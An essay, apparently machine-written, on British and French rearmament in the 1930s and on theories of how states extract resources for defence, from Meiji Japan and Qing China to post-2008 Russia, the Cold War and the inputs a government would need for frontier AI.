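Spending on equipment and stores for the armed services rose from £37.2 million in the year ending March 1934 to £273.1 million in the year ending March 1939. The air force's share rose from about 25 percent to 40 percent, while the navy's fell from 56 percent to 30 percent. The army's share rose from under 19 percent to about 25 percent, though from a very low base. After five years of quarrelling, Britain's leaders had given priority to the air force, which was a defensible choice.

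### The turn of 1938 and 1939

After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the Chancellor again objected to the Air Ministry's plans, saying that Britain could not reach the proposed figures without becoming a different kind of nation. But by then the aircraft factories had all the orders they could handle, so ministers, chaired by Chamberlain, asked industry how many aircraft it could build at most. On 27 April the Cabinet approved Scheme L, for 12,000 aircraft in two years. The previous programme, Scheme F of 1936, had aimed for 8,000 in three years and had delivered 4,500 after two.

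The rest of the policy moved more slowly. In March 1938 the economist John Maynard Keynes complained of a paralysis of will: "We just rearm a little more, grovel a little more". That September Chamberlain agreed at Munich to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Two months later, Layton quotes him telling the Cabinet that the government was driving "two horses abreast, conciliation and rearmament". In March 1939 Hitler took most of what remained of Czechoslovakia. The government then agreed to conscription and to the Ministry of Supply that Churchill had been demanding for years.

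The occupation of Prague changed ministers' view of Hitler's intentions. It gave them little new information about the number of German aircraft, because intelligence reports had described rapid German growth since the autumn of 1936. The argument about urgency ended almost at once, much as the early neoclassical realists would expect of leaders who revise their beliefs in jumps.

### Spending beside Germany's

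British figures vary with the source and the definition of national income, so the table gives two sets. The main British percentages for 1934, 1937 and 1938 come from Weldon. Those for 1935 and 1936, marked with an asterisk, are estimates made by dividing Crafts's spending totals by national income, assuming that income rose evenly between 1934 and 1937. The other British estimates come from Tinline, Frontier Economics' *Comparisons are odious* and History Learning Site (2012). The German figures come from a student journal, *Populo Spring 2019* (2019), and History Learning Site gives the same figures from 1935 onward. British financial years begin in April.

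| Year | Germany, % of national income | Britain, % | Britain, other estimates, % | British defence spending, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 3 | – | 2.2 | 107.9 |
| 1934 | 6 | 2.8 | – | 113.9 |
| 1935 | 8 | 3.2* | 2 to 2.5 | 136.9 |
| 1936 | 13 | 4.1* | 5 | 186.1 |
| 1937 | 13 | 5.5 | 3.8 to 7 | 262 |
| 1938 | 17 | 7.7 | 8 | 382.5 |
| 1939 | 23 | – | 22 | – |

The estimates for 1937 differ by nearly a factor of two. By every estimate, Germany devoted close to twice Britain's share or more to the military in each year from 1935 to 1938, and the gap in percentage points was wider in 1938 than in 1934. The figures for 1939 include four months of war. *Military Keynesianism* (Harrison 2019) puts the averages for 1920 to 1938 at 3.0 percent for Britain and 3.3 percent for Germany, but Germany did most of its spending in the last few of those years.

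### Underbalancing or buying time

Schweller considers this a clear case of underbalancing. British leaders would not risk political stability at home for more security abroad. The public wanted social spending after the Depression, a traditional alliance would have made domestic policy depend on foreign partners, and Chamberlain had an electoral interest in peace. Strengthening the air force and anti-aircraft defences was a half-measure against bombing. Once leaders agreed that Germany was a threat, they split over whether to appease it more actively or form the alliance with France and the Soviet Union that Churchill proposed.

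Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, reject this picture. They argue that a state may appease a rival to satisfy its grievances, to free itself to face a greater threat, or to gain time, and that Britain's aim was mainly to gain time. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi danger, had concluded by the time of the Rhineland crisis of 1936 that the military balance already favoured Germany, and expected rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade. Concessions were meant to delay war until Britain was ready. Christopher Layne agrees that Chamberlain was buying time, but thinks he hoped Britain would become strong enough to deter war altogether.

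Both readings fit the slow rise in total spending, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. Schweller's reading would be supported by cabinet papers in which ministers accept the danger but refuse to fund rearmament because they fear voters, or by money spent for show or divided up to placate the armed services. The buying-time reading would be supported by papers that name a date of readiness and compare what each country will have by then, or by early spending on factories, reserves and new designs, which add to military strength only later.

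The spending record fits Schweller's reading well in 1934 and 1935, when the government expanded the first-line air force for show, but less well from about 1936. Scheme F put many more aircraft into reserve while holding first-line numbers roughly level, and the Air Ministry began building "shadow" factories for wartime output. A government that only wanted to calm the public would have had little reason to do either.

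The documents give less support to the idea of a calculated delay. *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022) presents appeasement as a puzzle because Germany gained more from the extra time than Britain did. Between October 1938 and September 1939, the German air force grew by 179 percent and the British by 91 percent. Germany also went from three armoured divisions to six and took over Czechoslovakia's arms and arms industry. British planners had seen the trend. A proposal of October 1937 aimed to reach by the summer of 1941 the front-line air strength that Germany was expected to have by late 1938.

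Pischedda blames "competition neglect", the habit of focusing on one's own future strength and assuming that the competitor's will not change. On 22 March 1938, when the Cabinet discussed whether to guarantee Czechoslovakia, Chamberlain and his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, argued against it because Britain was unready. A minister not named in the minutes granted that the position in aircraft and guns was bad, but asked whether the relative position would be any better "tomorrow". The others replied that the air force would have modern aircraft in two years, but did not say whether Germany would gain more in that time. Nobody asked the service chiefs until 16 September how the military balance would change if Germany absorbed Czechoslovakia, and they had not finished the study when Chamberlain signed at Munich.

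Britain's trade policy also fits badly with the idea that the government expected war and was preparing for it. Britain kept granting export credits for trade with Germany until late August 1939. When a bank chairman warned in 1936 that economic concessions were helping Germany to rearm, the Foreign Office replied that the concessions strengthened the peace party in Berlin. With these concessions, Britain was pursuing the first kind of appeasement alongside the third.

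Defenders of the delay can point to Britain's gains in air defence. In September 1938 only 6 of its 26 home-defence fighter squadrons had the most modern aircraft. A year later 26 of 39 did, the coastal radar chain was working, and monthly aircraft output had just passed Germany's. These gains mattered greatly in 1940. But the Cabinet hardly mentioned Spitfires, Hurricanes or radar in its arguments at the time, so the gains are weak evidence that ministers reasoned well. Some historians also think Britain and France would have done better to fight in 1938, when Germany's western defences were unfinished and French divisions outnumbered German ones in the west by five to one.

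Disagreement among leaders about urgency and remedy largely explains Britain's thin rearmament programmes of 1934 and 1935 and its long refusal to set priorities between the services. By March 1938, however, most of the Cabinet agreed to wait, so a lack of elite consensus does not easily explain that decision.

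## The state's ability to raise resources: from Meiji Japan to the Cold War

Once British ministers decided to rearm in earnest, they had the means. Tax officials already knew roughly what people earned, lenders trusted the Treasury to repay them, and in the spring of 1939 Parliament passed conscription within weeks. Other governments have seen a danger just as clearly but been unable to raise the money or the men. Neoclassical realists attribute this to weak extractive capacity.

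### How states raise resources

Governments raise resources mostly in five ways. Taxes bring in a steady income, but the state needs officials who can find out what people own or earn and who hand over what they collect. Borrowing raises large sums quickly if lenders expect to be repaid, which usually depends on taxes. Conscription gives an army people it couldn't afford to hire, but takes them away from farms and factories. Requisition means taking goods, ships or buildings, often at a price the state sets. It is fast, but owners who expect it hide their goods or stop investing. A government can also bargain with the owners of capital, offering contracts, tax breaks or protection from competitors if they build what it wants. Owners can refuse, so they keep some control over what gets built.

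*State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing* (Borges, Smith and Eslami, 2025) uses the political scientist Elias Götz's definition of state capacity, which combines extraction, the ability to mobilise resources and collect taxes, with autonomy, the ability to make decisions and carry them out against the wishes of powerful interest groups. A government with plenty of revenue may still spend it on the wrong things if the groups that provide the money also decide how to spend it.

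Some scholars measure capacity by military spending. That makes the theory circular, because capacity is supposed to explain spending. Tax revenue as a share of national income is better, but it measures only what a state collects now, and a frightened state may be able to collect much more.

### A rich country with a weak state

In *From Wealth to Power*, Zakaria (1999) tested the idea that a country's expansion depends more on state power than on national power, using 54 occasions between 1865 and 1908 when the United States could have extended its influence abroad. According to a review by FEE, an American free-market foundation (*From Wealth to Power*, 1999), the United States took 6 of 22 opportunities from 1865 to 1889, including the purchase of Alaska. From 1889 to 1908 it took 25 of 32, including the annexation of Hawaii and the seizure of Puerto Rico, Cuba and the Philippines from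 Spain.

In the first period, presidents and their secretaries of state often wanted to expand and couldn't. William Seward, secretary of state in the 1860s, had many plans for expansion, and Senator Charles Sumner was determined to block them. Over the next decades the executive gained power. Civil service reform weakened the practice of giving government jobs as political rewards, the foreign service and the armed forces grew, and Congress lost its long fight to control foreign policy. Most of the pressure for a larger state came from industrialisation, and little came from foreign threats. That supports Zakaria's argument, because the state grew for reasons largely separate from the foreign policy it later made possible.

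But Amr Sabet objects in a review of the book that the state also grew because the country was getting richer. In the early 1880s, once the government's finances had eased, Congress became more willing to fund its requests. If national wealth produces state power, state power looks less like an independent cause. Sabet also points out that the Civil War had shown how much the government could extract when it had to. The government may therefore have had the capacity all along and lacked only the will to use it.

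FEE also points out that James Polk, president from 1845 to 1849, expanded the country enthusiastically with a far weaker government than that of the 1880s, which fits the theory poorly. In *A theory of growing concerns* (Times Higher Education, 1998), the philosopher Alan Ryan calls the theory close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that states expand when they can. Ryan also notes that Zakaria admits it doesn't help explain American policy in the 1930s, when a much stronger federal government stayed out of European affairs.

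These objections weaken the idea that capacity drives ambition more than the idea that capacity limits it. Seward did face a Senate that would not pay. A state that can't raise resources will do less than its leaders want, but the ability to raise them may still lead to very little action.

### Taliaferro's model

Zakaria asked when states expand. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, applied the same idea to how they respond to danger. His account starts with external vulnerability, which depends on the distribution of power, geography and whether military technology favours attackers or defenders. State power, which he defines as the ability to take resources by force or obtain them by agreement, then affects how a government responds. He traces this power to institutions, nationalism and ideology. The government may imitate the most successful states, invent something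 new to counter them, or carry on as before.

| External vulnerability | State power | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Imitate the leading states, at least at first |
| High | Low | Struggle to imitate, and fall further behind |
| Low | High | Innovate, to be safer in the long run |
| Low | Low | Carry on as before |

A state in immediate danger copies other states because it needs something that already works. Innovation takes longer and may fail, so it suits a state with money and time to spare. In the model, a state can also underreact without misjudging its rival, because its government may know what it should copy but be unable to pay for it.

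### Qing China and Meiji Japan

Taliaferro (2012), in *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction*, contrasts two neighbours that faced the same Western powers in the nineteenth century. China's Qing dynasty lost the First Opium War to Britain in 1842 and the Second to Britain and France in 1860. Rebellions were also tearing the country apart in those decades. Provincial leaders tried to reform the army and build an arms industry during the Tongzhi Restoration of 1862 to 1874. These and later reforms kept the dynasty going until 1911 but did not stop China's relative decline.

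In July 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry brought warships into Edo Bay. The shogun, Japan's military ruler, couldn't defend the country. In 1867 and 1868, samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew the shogunate in the name of the young Emperor Meiji. The new leaders spent the next twenty years copying European practice.

The Meiji government's first problem was that it owned so little. Around 260 lords ran domains with their own administrations and armed forces. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) describes how the government dismantled these domains. In 1869 the lords surrendered their land and population registers to the emperor, and from 1871 the government replaced the domains with prefectures under its own officials. It also cut the samurai's hereditary stipends as far as it dared and negotiated down part of its foreign debt.

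The Meiji leaders turned to land for revenue. Treaties with the Western powers left them almost no room to raise tariffs, and they feared that heavy taxes on commerce would stifle the industry they wanted to build. In 1873 they introduced a cash tax of 3 percent of the assessed value of land. The old levies had varied with the harvest and the decisions of local lords, whereas the new tax gave the treasury a predictable income. Village headmen had previously organised both the payment of taxes and the protests against them, so taxing individual owners also removed the body through which people used to resist. Farmers protested anyway, and in 1877 the government cut the rate to 2.5 percent.

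Conscription also began in 1873. The army followed French models and the navy British ones. By 1877 the conscripts had put down the last big samurai rebellion, which also tested whether the state could enforce its new claims on a class that had lived off taxes.

China's finances, by contrast, weakened. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor froze the quota for the tax on adult men, and revenue did not keep pace as the population more than doubled over the next century and a half. To fight the Taiping rebels, provincial governors raised their own armies in the 1850s and paid for them with a new tax on goods in transit, much of which never reached Beijing. After Japan defeated China in 1895, the peace treaty imposed an indemnity of 200 million taels of silver, more than twice the Qing government's yearly revenue. China had to borrow abroad to pay it, and Japan spent most of the money on its armed forces.

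By the 1870s the two countries fit Taliaferro's model well. Both were vulnerable, but only Japan could extract resources and imitate other states well enough. But Haym and Motin stress that in the middle of the century the Chinese state reached much further into its society than the shogunate did into Japan's. An analyst comparing the two countries in 1850 would have expected China to cope better. The model explains the outcome only after Japan had built its state, and doesn't explain why Japan built one while China's weakened.

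Haym and Motin suggest that the two countries responded differently because of their past positions. China had dominated Asia for centuries, so its officials had good reason to trust their institutions, and many had careers that depended on them. In the 1860s, the dominant conservative view in Beijing was still that China could beat the Europeans if it really wanted to. Japan had long been weak, so its leaders had fewer such beliefs to give up. If this is right, China's failure began with its beliefs and only later became a failure to raise resources.

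The argument is attractive but doesn't fit Japan's timetable especially well. Haym and Motin expect a weak state to take only a few years to recognise the problem and start fundamental reform. Japanese leaders understood the foreign danger after the First Opium War, and Perry's arrival in 1853 made it plain, yet the decisive reforms came only after 1868 and took a civil war. Satsuma and Chōshū, the domains that led the overthrow of the shogunate, had faced the danger most directly, since Western ships bombarded them in 1863 and 1864.

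*Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* offers a third explanation, based on size. A foreign threat pushes a small state towards central control, but a large state may face several threats at once, with conflicting demands. A Qing emperor facing Russians in the north, Europeans on the coast and rebels inland had good reason to let provincial governors raise troops, even though this drained the central government. Two countries are too few to settle which explanation matters most. In all the explanations, though, a threat can either increase or reduce a state's capacity to extract resources.

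### Capacity without a reason to use it: Russia after 2008

Borges and colleagues argue that even a state with plenty of capacity may leave it unused. Earlier writers, they think, assumed that better tax collection more or less turns into better armed forces. In their own version, several things have to happen in between:

state capacity → a shock → leaders reassess their forces → modernisation → testing in battle → balancing

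The shock is a major incident, such as a war, in which force or the threat of force shows that the existing defence policy doesn't work.

By Götz's account, the Russian state was weak from 1995 to 2003. Its tax system had broken down, business tycoons shaped policy and money flowed abroad. The government then brought in a new tax code, ended tax concessions to the regions and reorganised the tax service. Tax revenue rose from 9.2 percent of GDP in 1998 to 24.5 percent in 2006, according to figures that Borges and colleagues cite.

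The armed forces barely improved in those years. The government abandoned an armaments programme launched in 2000, and another from 2006 achieved little. A scheme to replace conscripts with professional soldiers failed between 2003 and 2007. About 55 percent of the air force's equipment was out of commission.

In August 2008 Russia fought a five-day war with Georgia. It won through superior numbers, but its units lacked a unified command, and some officers had to send orders by civilian mobile phone. The defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, admitted that only 10 percent of Russian equipment was modern. Within two months he announced a major reform of the forces. At the end of 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev approved a ten-year programme, worth 20 trillion roubles (roughly $348 billion at 2017 exchange rates), to make 70 percent of equipment modern by 2020. Officials reported 59.9 percent by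 the end of 2017 and 67 percent two years later. Russian troops tried out some of the new equipment during the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and used much more of it in Syria, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Borges and colleagues call this a plausibility probe, a case study that shows how a theory could work before anyone tests it. They picked Russia because it had puzzled them, so the case can't independently confirm the theory, and they don't claim that the sequence holds elsewhere. A proper test would need to examine states that had capacity and a shock but did nothing, or that modernised without a shock.

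The Russian evidence is also weakened by the failed programmes before 2008, which suggest that leaders already wanted better forces but couldn't get them from the defence ministry and the arms industry. The war may have made leaders push harder, or it may only have given a new minister an excuse to overrule the generals. Some of the delay could also be the normal time needed to develop weapons, since a state whose tax revenue recovers in 2004 can't have a new missile by 2006.

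Their definition of balancing includes any military action against a threat, and they treat the invasion of Ukraine as balancing against the West, so a war far out of proportion to the danger would still count as balancing. The model might explain why a state stops underreacting, but it can't be used to identify when the state starts overreacting.

The British Cabinet approved its largest aircraft programme after Germany annexed Austria, sixteen months before the German invasion of Poland in 1939. Borges and colleagues, who mention Britain as a parallel, say it took that invasion to make Britain balance decisively. This is true of going to war, but the aircraft programme followed a smaller shock, which is the more useful lesson for a government that hopes to act before a war.

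### When a state can extract too much

The Cold War is the main evidence against the idea, suggested by the earlier cases, that more state capacity is better. War, or the threat of it, usually strengthens states, because governments tax more, draft soldiers, control industry and suppress dissent. By the late 1940s many Americans feared that their country would become a "garrison state", organised around military needs. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg 2000) argues that suspicion of state power in American institutions and public opinion prevented this. For example, Congress refused to bring in universal military training, and the government came to buy most of its weapons from private firms instead of making them in its own arsenals.

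The Soviet leadership faced no such resistance. American budget records put national defence at about 14 percent of GDP in 1953, during the Korean War, about 9 percent in 1968 and about 6 percent in 1986. Estimates for the Soviet Union are much less certain. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its figure, from between 6 and 8 percent of national product to between 11 and 13. In the mid-1980s it settled on 15 to 17 percent, and some outside economists gave higher figures. The 1976 revision came mainly from a new estimate of what Soviet weapons cost to make, not from the discovery of more weapons, which implied that Soviet industry was less efficient than the agency had thought.

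A state that spends a larger share of its output on defence than its rival isn't necessarily overspending. By the CIA's estimates, the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one. If the United States spent 6 percent of its output on defence, the Soviet Union had to spend about 12 percent of its own to match it, even without counting America's allies. Only spending above that level needs a further explanation.

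Becker (1981), in the RAND essay *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, tried to explain why the Soviet military budget had grown steadily for two decades while the economy slowed. Becker doubted that threats from abroad explained much of this, and pointed to the leadership's own priorities and a decision-making system that kept reproducing them. In Götz's terms, the Soviet state could extract plenty of resources but perhaps had less autonomy than it seemed, since the military and the arms industry were powerful interest groups.

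Military overspending is hard to correct because it brings immediate benefits while the economic damage builds up slowly. Suppose heavy military spending cuts annual growth from 3 percent to 2 percent. After one year hardly anyone notices. After 25 years the economy is about a fifth smaller than it would have been, and the state has to take a larger share of it to buy the same forces. In a democracy, taxpayers and lenders complain long before then.

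The limits on what the American state could extract may even have helped it compete with the Soviet Union. Friedberg thinks they pushed the United States towards technology, and according to the Claremont Review of Books, the constant American search for a technical edge seems to have placed a real burden on the Soviet Union over time. The Alexander Hamilton Society's study guide to his book, *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, goes further and describes a Soviet system that overinvested in military power until it collapsed. That account is probably too simple, because central planning would have held the Soviet economy back even with a smaller army.

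Geography also made American restraint less risky. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Domin 2002), a review of Friedberg's book, notes that the United States had faced comparatively little military threat for much of its history. Qing China, with rebels inland and foreign warships on its coast, could not have succeeded with so weak a treasury.

### Chips, electricity, capital and staff

The scarce inputs for frontier AI are advanced chips, electricity, capital and skilled staff. Private companies hold most of them, and American companies spend far more on AI than the American government does. Even a state that is good at collecting taxes therefore still has to get these inputs from their owners, by directing the owners through law, borrowing the inputs for a time, or buying them.

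Chips are the easiest input to direct, because large data centres are few and hard to hide, and a government could order their owners to run its work first. Staff are the hardest to direct. A state can conscript and train soldiers, but an unwilling engineer can emigrate, or do poor work without anyone being able to prove it. Governments will mostly have to hire engineers or borrow them through contracts with their employers. China's policy of merging civilian and military development is partly a way of borrowing on a large scale, since it ties private manufacturers and investors to defence contractors and military research institutes.

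Electricity depends heavily on the state even where private firms generate it, because officials decide who may build power lines and where. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), compares two lines. China built a 1,287-mile, 7.2-gigawatt line in under three years. A 732-mile, 3-gigawatt American line took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking because of permits, environmental reviews and negotiations between jurisdictions. Kalra and colleagues chose well-documented projects, so the pair may exaggerate the usual difference. They also note that state direction can cause waste. China has built renewable power faster than the lines to carry it, so some of it goes unused, and Saudi Arabia has kept putting public money into Neom, a planned desert city that private investors have largely avoided.

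Zakaria's distinction between national power and state power also applies to computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has 100 units of computing power and its government can call on 5 percent of it, while a rival has 40 units and its government can call on 30 percent. The first government has 5 units and the rival government has 12. If the first government could raise its share to 15 percent in an emergency, it would have 15 units, more than the rival government. But if companies expected this and built a quarter less, the country would have only 75 units and its government about 11, slightly fewer than the rival government.

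Governments may not need to raise many resources if companies are already racing for profit. They need capacity mainly for things the market won't pay for, such as secure data centres for military use and thorough safety testing. They also need it to slow companies down, which depends more on Götz's second ability, autonomy from powerful interest groups, than on money. A government that can easily pay companies to go faster may be unable to make them stop.

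## Divided societies and weak governments: France in the 1930s

Unlike Qing China, France in the 1930s had a working tax administration, national conscription and an arms industry that had supplied armies in the First World War. Yet it did not build warplanes in large numbers until 1939. Schweller blames a divided society and governments that were easy to bring down.

### Refusing and not asking

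Low social cohesion and high regime vulnerability tend to occur together, but they cause problems at different points. When social cohesion is low, some group refuses a sacrifice the government asks for because it thinks the sacrifice will serve its opponents. A worker may turn down overtime if he expects the profit to go to an owner who wants to break his union, and the owner may refuse to buy machines if he expects the state to take his factory, even if both are patriots who believe the enemy is dangerous.

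A vulnerable government may never ask the public for sacrifices. Ministers who think a tax rise or a longer working week would cost them their majority put it off, even if the public would have accepted it. Some leaders fear for the whole political order as well as their own jobs, and according to Stangler's review for E-International Relations, they may also fear the armed forces they would have to mobilise. When people refuse a government's demands, the record shows strikes, capital flight and obstruction, whereas when a government is afraid to ask, it shows shelved proposals and decisions postponed until after an election.

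An outside threat can also pull a divided society together, which political scientists call the rally effect. The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that this happens only if people already feel they belong to one group worth preserving and see the threat as aimed at all of them. Otherwise a threat can deepen the split, since each side accuses the other of helping the enemy. It probably also matters whether each side trusts the other to carry a fair share of the burden. A sudden shock should help a weak government more than a slow buildup abroad, because opposing the government right after a shock looks disloyal.

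### From the riots of 1934 to the Popular Front

France had twelve prime ministers between 1929 and 1934. On 6 February 1934 a right-wing demonstration in Paris turned violent, and fifteen people died. *Supply-Side Policies in the Depression* (Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland, 2015) describes how the shock pushed the Radicals, Socialists and Communists into an alliance, the Popular Front, which won the election of May 1936 under the Socialist Léon Blum. Workers responded with more than 12,000 strikes in June. Some people hoped for a revolution and others feared one. To end the strikes, employers agreed to raise wages by 7 to 15 percent, and the government introduced two weeks of paid holiday and a 40-hour week.

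The army had bought little new equipment by then. Garraud (2005), in *La politique française de réarmement de 1936 à 1940*, counts 34 modern tanks in June 1936. The quarrelling cabinets were not the only cause. The army's heavy tank had also waited on the disarmament conference in Geneva, which was considering a ban on such tanks, and many of the weapons France later ordered existed only as prototypes until 1935. Germany also had very little equipment in those years.

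Regime vulnerability is clearer in the spring of 1936. German troops entered the Rhineland in March, and the French government did not answer with a rearmament programme until 7 September. Garraud attributes the delay to party politics and the approaching election. But frequent changes of cabinet harmed rearmament less than one might expect, because Édouard Daladier, a Radical, was minister of war continuously from 1936 to 1940.

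### Money for arms

The September programme fits Schweller's argument poorly. Three months after the largest strike wave in the Third Republic's history to that point, the government adopted what a conservative magazine of the time called the highest military spending proposed since the last war. Theatrum Belli's *Réarmement 1936-1938, l’effort de défense des gouvernements de Front Populaire*, an article by a French military study group, says the general staff had asked for 9 billion francs and Daladier raised this to 14 billion over four years. Communist deputies voted for the programme. Right-wing deputies abstained, officially because they did not want to look like warmongers, but the article argues that the real reason was that they would not give their votes to Blum. The article sets out to defend the Popular Front's record, so its account of the right's motives should be read with some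 caution.

Owners of capital were also wary of Blum. Between April and September 1936 the Bank of France's gold reserves fell from 117 million ounces to 95 million as people moved money abroad. Some ministers, probably including Blum, saw that devaluing the franc would help the economy, but the government put it off until 26 September because devaluation was unpopular.

In March 1937 Blum launched a loan for national defence. Lenders could choose repayment in francs, pounds or dollars, which protected them against another devaluation. The Chamber of Deputies approved the loan by 402 votes to 32. Investors took up the first 5 billion francs in a day, and another 3 billion in a day the following week. The veterans' union and the archbishop of Paris endorsed the loan, and even the main trade union confederation, the CGT, bought 250,000 francs' worth. The response looks patriotic, but the terms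 were also generous, and nobody can separate the two motives. At the least, the loan shows that people who would not trust Blum with their savings would still lend for defence once the state took on the risk of devaluation.

The truce was short. Capital flight put new pressure on the franc in June 1937, the Senate refused to grant Blum emergency powers, and he resigned. Cohen-Setton and colleagues doubt that capital flight harmed the economy. The loss of gold forced the devaluation of 1936, after which industrial production rose 12 percent in nine months. On this view, capital flight threatened governments much more than it threatened industry.

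### Quarrels in the factories

Money alone was not enough to build aircraft, because French aircraft firms were mostly small workshops, good at designing prototypes but badly equipped for mass production. The Popular Front nationalised much of the industry, along with some arms workshops, and in 1937 the air minister, Pierre Cot, gave the CGT seats on the boards of the new national companies. *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (Chapman, 1990) describes what happened next.

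The conduct of workers and employers fits the idea that groups refuse sacrifices that seem to benefit their opponents. Soon after the Spanish Civil War broke out in 1936, workers at one aircraft plant near Paris asked to work unpaid on Saturdays to build planes for the Spanish Republic. In Toulouse, workers who had won a say in hiring gave up a holiday weekend to finish an order for Air France. Yet these workers' unions fought hard against a longer week when they thought employers would gain from it. Among employers, the head of one national company refused to announce elections for a factory advisory committee because he regarded it as a soviet, and the prime minister supported him. The arms makers Schneider and Brandt moved plans out of workshops that the state was taking over, lured staff away, and built walls to cut the workshops off.

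Giving up the 40-hour week was the most contested sacrifice. The law cut the week from 48 hours without cutting weekly pay, so an hour of labour cost 20 percent more, and a factory needed 20 percent more workers to put in the same hours. Skilled aircraft and arms workers were scarce, so new machines often stood idle. The law reached different industries on different dates, mostly for technical reasons, and Cohen-Setton and colleagues used these differences to estimate its effect on industry in general. They found that an industry's output fell by roughly 5 percent when the law took effect there, and that the total loss may have been as large as 15 percent.

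Garraud agrees that the law slowed rearmament but does not think it was the main cause of the delay. Machine tools were old, the state paid its suppliers late, and employers remembered that it had cancelled orders en masse in 1918. The strikes of 1936 could not have delayed a programme that came into force only in January 1937. Strikes stopped the aircraft factories twice in 1938, but they do not seem to have hit the rest of the arms industry especially hard.

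In January 1938 General Joseph Vuillemin, who commanded an air corps, warned Cot that in a war with Germany "French aviation would be crushed in a few days". Cot had already drawn up a large expansion plan but lacked the political support to get it funded, and he lost his post in a cabinet reshuffle that month. His successor, Guy La Chambre, was close to Daladier and had far fewer enemies in business and the air force. La Chambre won approval for a plan that drew heavily on Cot's.

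### The recovery under Daladier

Daladier became prime minister in April 1938. After Germany annexed Austria, the government added 12 billion francs for arms, mainly anti-aircraft guns. In the autumn Daladier moved to loosen the 40-hour week, and the CGT union confederation called a general strike for 30 November. The strike failed and employers sacked many of the strikers. By March 1939 defence plants could legally work 60 hours a week. After German troops entered Prague that month, the government adopted a further arms programme of almost 65 billion francs, to run until 1943.

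Output rose quickly. La Chambre told deputies that monthly warplane production had risen from 73 in December 1938 to 100 in January, and that he expected 200 in April, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *French Warplanes* (1939). The Taranaki Daily News' *Aircraft Production* (1939) reported his claim, made by the end of November, that the industry had built more in ten months of 1939 than in the previous four years. Daladier said the number of factories on defence work had risen from fewer than 3,000 to 6,000 in a year, according to the Evening Post's *French Activity* (1939). These are ministers' claims, made to impress Parliament and probably Berlin, but historians also describe a steep rise.

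The table compares France with Germany. The French spending figures, which Garraud quotes from the historian Jean-Louis Crémieux-Brilhac, cover only arms. The German ones, from *Populo Spring 2019*, cover all military spending, so only the growth rates can be compared, and only roughly. French prices rose steeply after 1936, which exaggerates the French increase. The German aircraft figure is the monthly average of a commonly cited total of about 5,200 for 1938, and it includes trainers and transports.

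| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 1939 | 42 million | over 80 million |
| Spending in 1935 | 4.4 billion francs | 6.0 billion marks |
| Spending in 1939 | 46.7 billion francs | 30.0 billion marks |
| Increase | 10.6 times | 5 times |
| Arms as a share of industrial output, January to August 1939 | 14.2% | 9% |
| Aircraft built per month | 73 in December 1938, 100 in January 1939 | about 430 in 1938 |

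By 1939 France was putting a larger share of its industry into arms than Germany was, yet at the start of that year it was building perhaps a quarter as many aircraft.

Output rose even though France's social divisions had not healed. The government had just defeated the unions in an open fight, and a 40 percent levy on overtime pay made workers still less keen on long hours. But the government was now willing to pick a side. Blum had tried to keep workers loyal without frightening investors and lost office when he couldn't. Daladier had the support of the right and could govern without the unions. Frankenstein, in *State interference and rearmament in France 1935-1939*, argues that the need to rearm against Hitler gave the French state new power to intervene in industry and banking and to arbitrate in social disputes. The recovery therefore suggests that regime vulnerability held France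 back more than low social cohesion did, because a government with a secure majority could override one of the quarrelling groups.

But some of the rise would have come under any government, because the new factories and machines ordered since 1936 were coming into use, the designs were ready, and Hitler had taken Austria and then the Sudetenland. Cohen-Setton and colleagues can't isolate the effect of ending the 40-hour week, because it ended in every industry at once and war followed within a year.

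### Schweller and his critics

Schweller describes interwar France as "extremely fragmented by deep and wide ideological and class divisions" and thinks its weak political system produced muddled leaders. Garraud disputes that France rearmed late. He argues that German rearmament started in earnest only in 1935 and that France began almost as soon as there was a threat. He also warns against reasoning backwards from the defeat of 1940 to conclude that a bad arms policy must have caused it.

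Separating land weapons from aircraft can partly reconcile the two views. France built about 3,800 tanks under its rearmament programmes, including more than 400 of its heaviest type, compared with about 300 of Germany's most powerful tanks. The same divided society produced plenty of tanks but too few aircraft. Industry could explain the difference, since aircraft technology was changing fast and the firms were tiny. But the aircraft factories also had the most militant unions and the most disputed nationalisations, so the comparison doesn't rule out Schweller's explanation.

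Historians who stress doctrine think the quantity of weapons mattered less than how armies used them. Theatrum Belli points out that France had more tanks than Germany in 1939, often with better armour and guns. In most of them, however, the commander also had to fire the gun. Germany combined tanks, aircraft and radio in a new way of fighting, and its political leaders backed the officers who proposed it. Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site, describes the French army's methods as defensive. Class conflict does not explain these differences in doctrine, though a divided leadership may have found it harder to overrule conservative generals.

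The historian Douglas Porch adds rivalry between and within the armed services, and a diplomatic problem. Because an alliance with the Soviet Union was ruled out, France depended on Britain, which was slow to commit to a land war. Caution could thus have been sensible for a country with half Germany's population and no firm ally. That argument justifies cautious diplomacy better than low aircraft production, since a country without allies has more reason to build aircraft. The shortage of aircraft also affected diplomacy, because Daladier knew that Germany outclassed France in the air when he went along with Chamberlain at Munich.

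In September 1939 the army called up so many workers that employment in the arms industry, excluding aircraft, fell from 1.3 million to 650,000, and production dropped just as the war began. The French state had no trouble mobilizing people here, but it sent too many of them to the army instead of the arms factories, mainly because the high command was worried about Germany's larger population.

### Who would pay for an AI race

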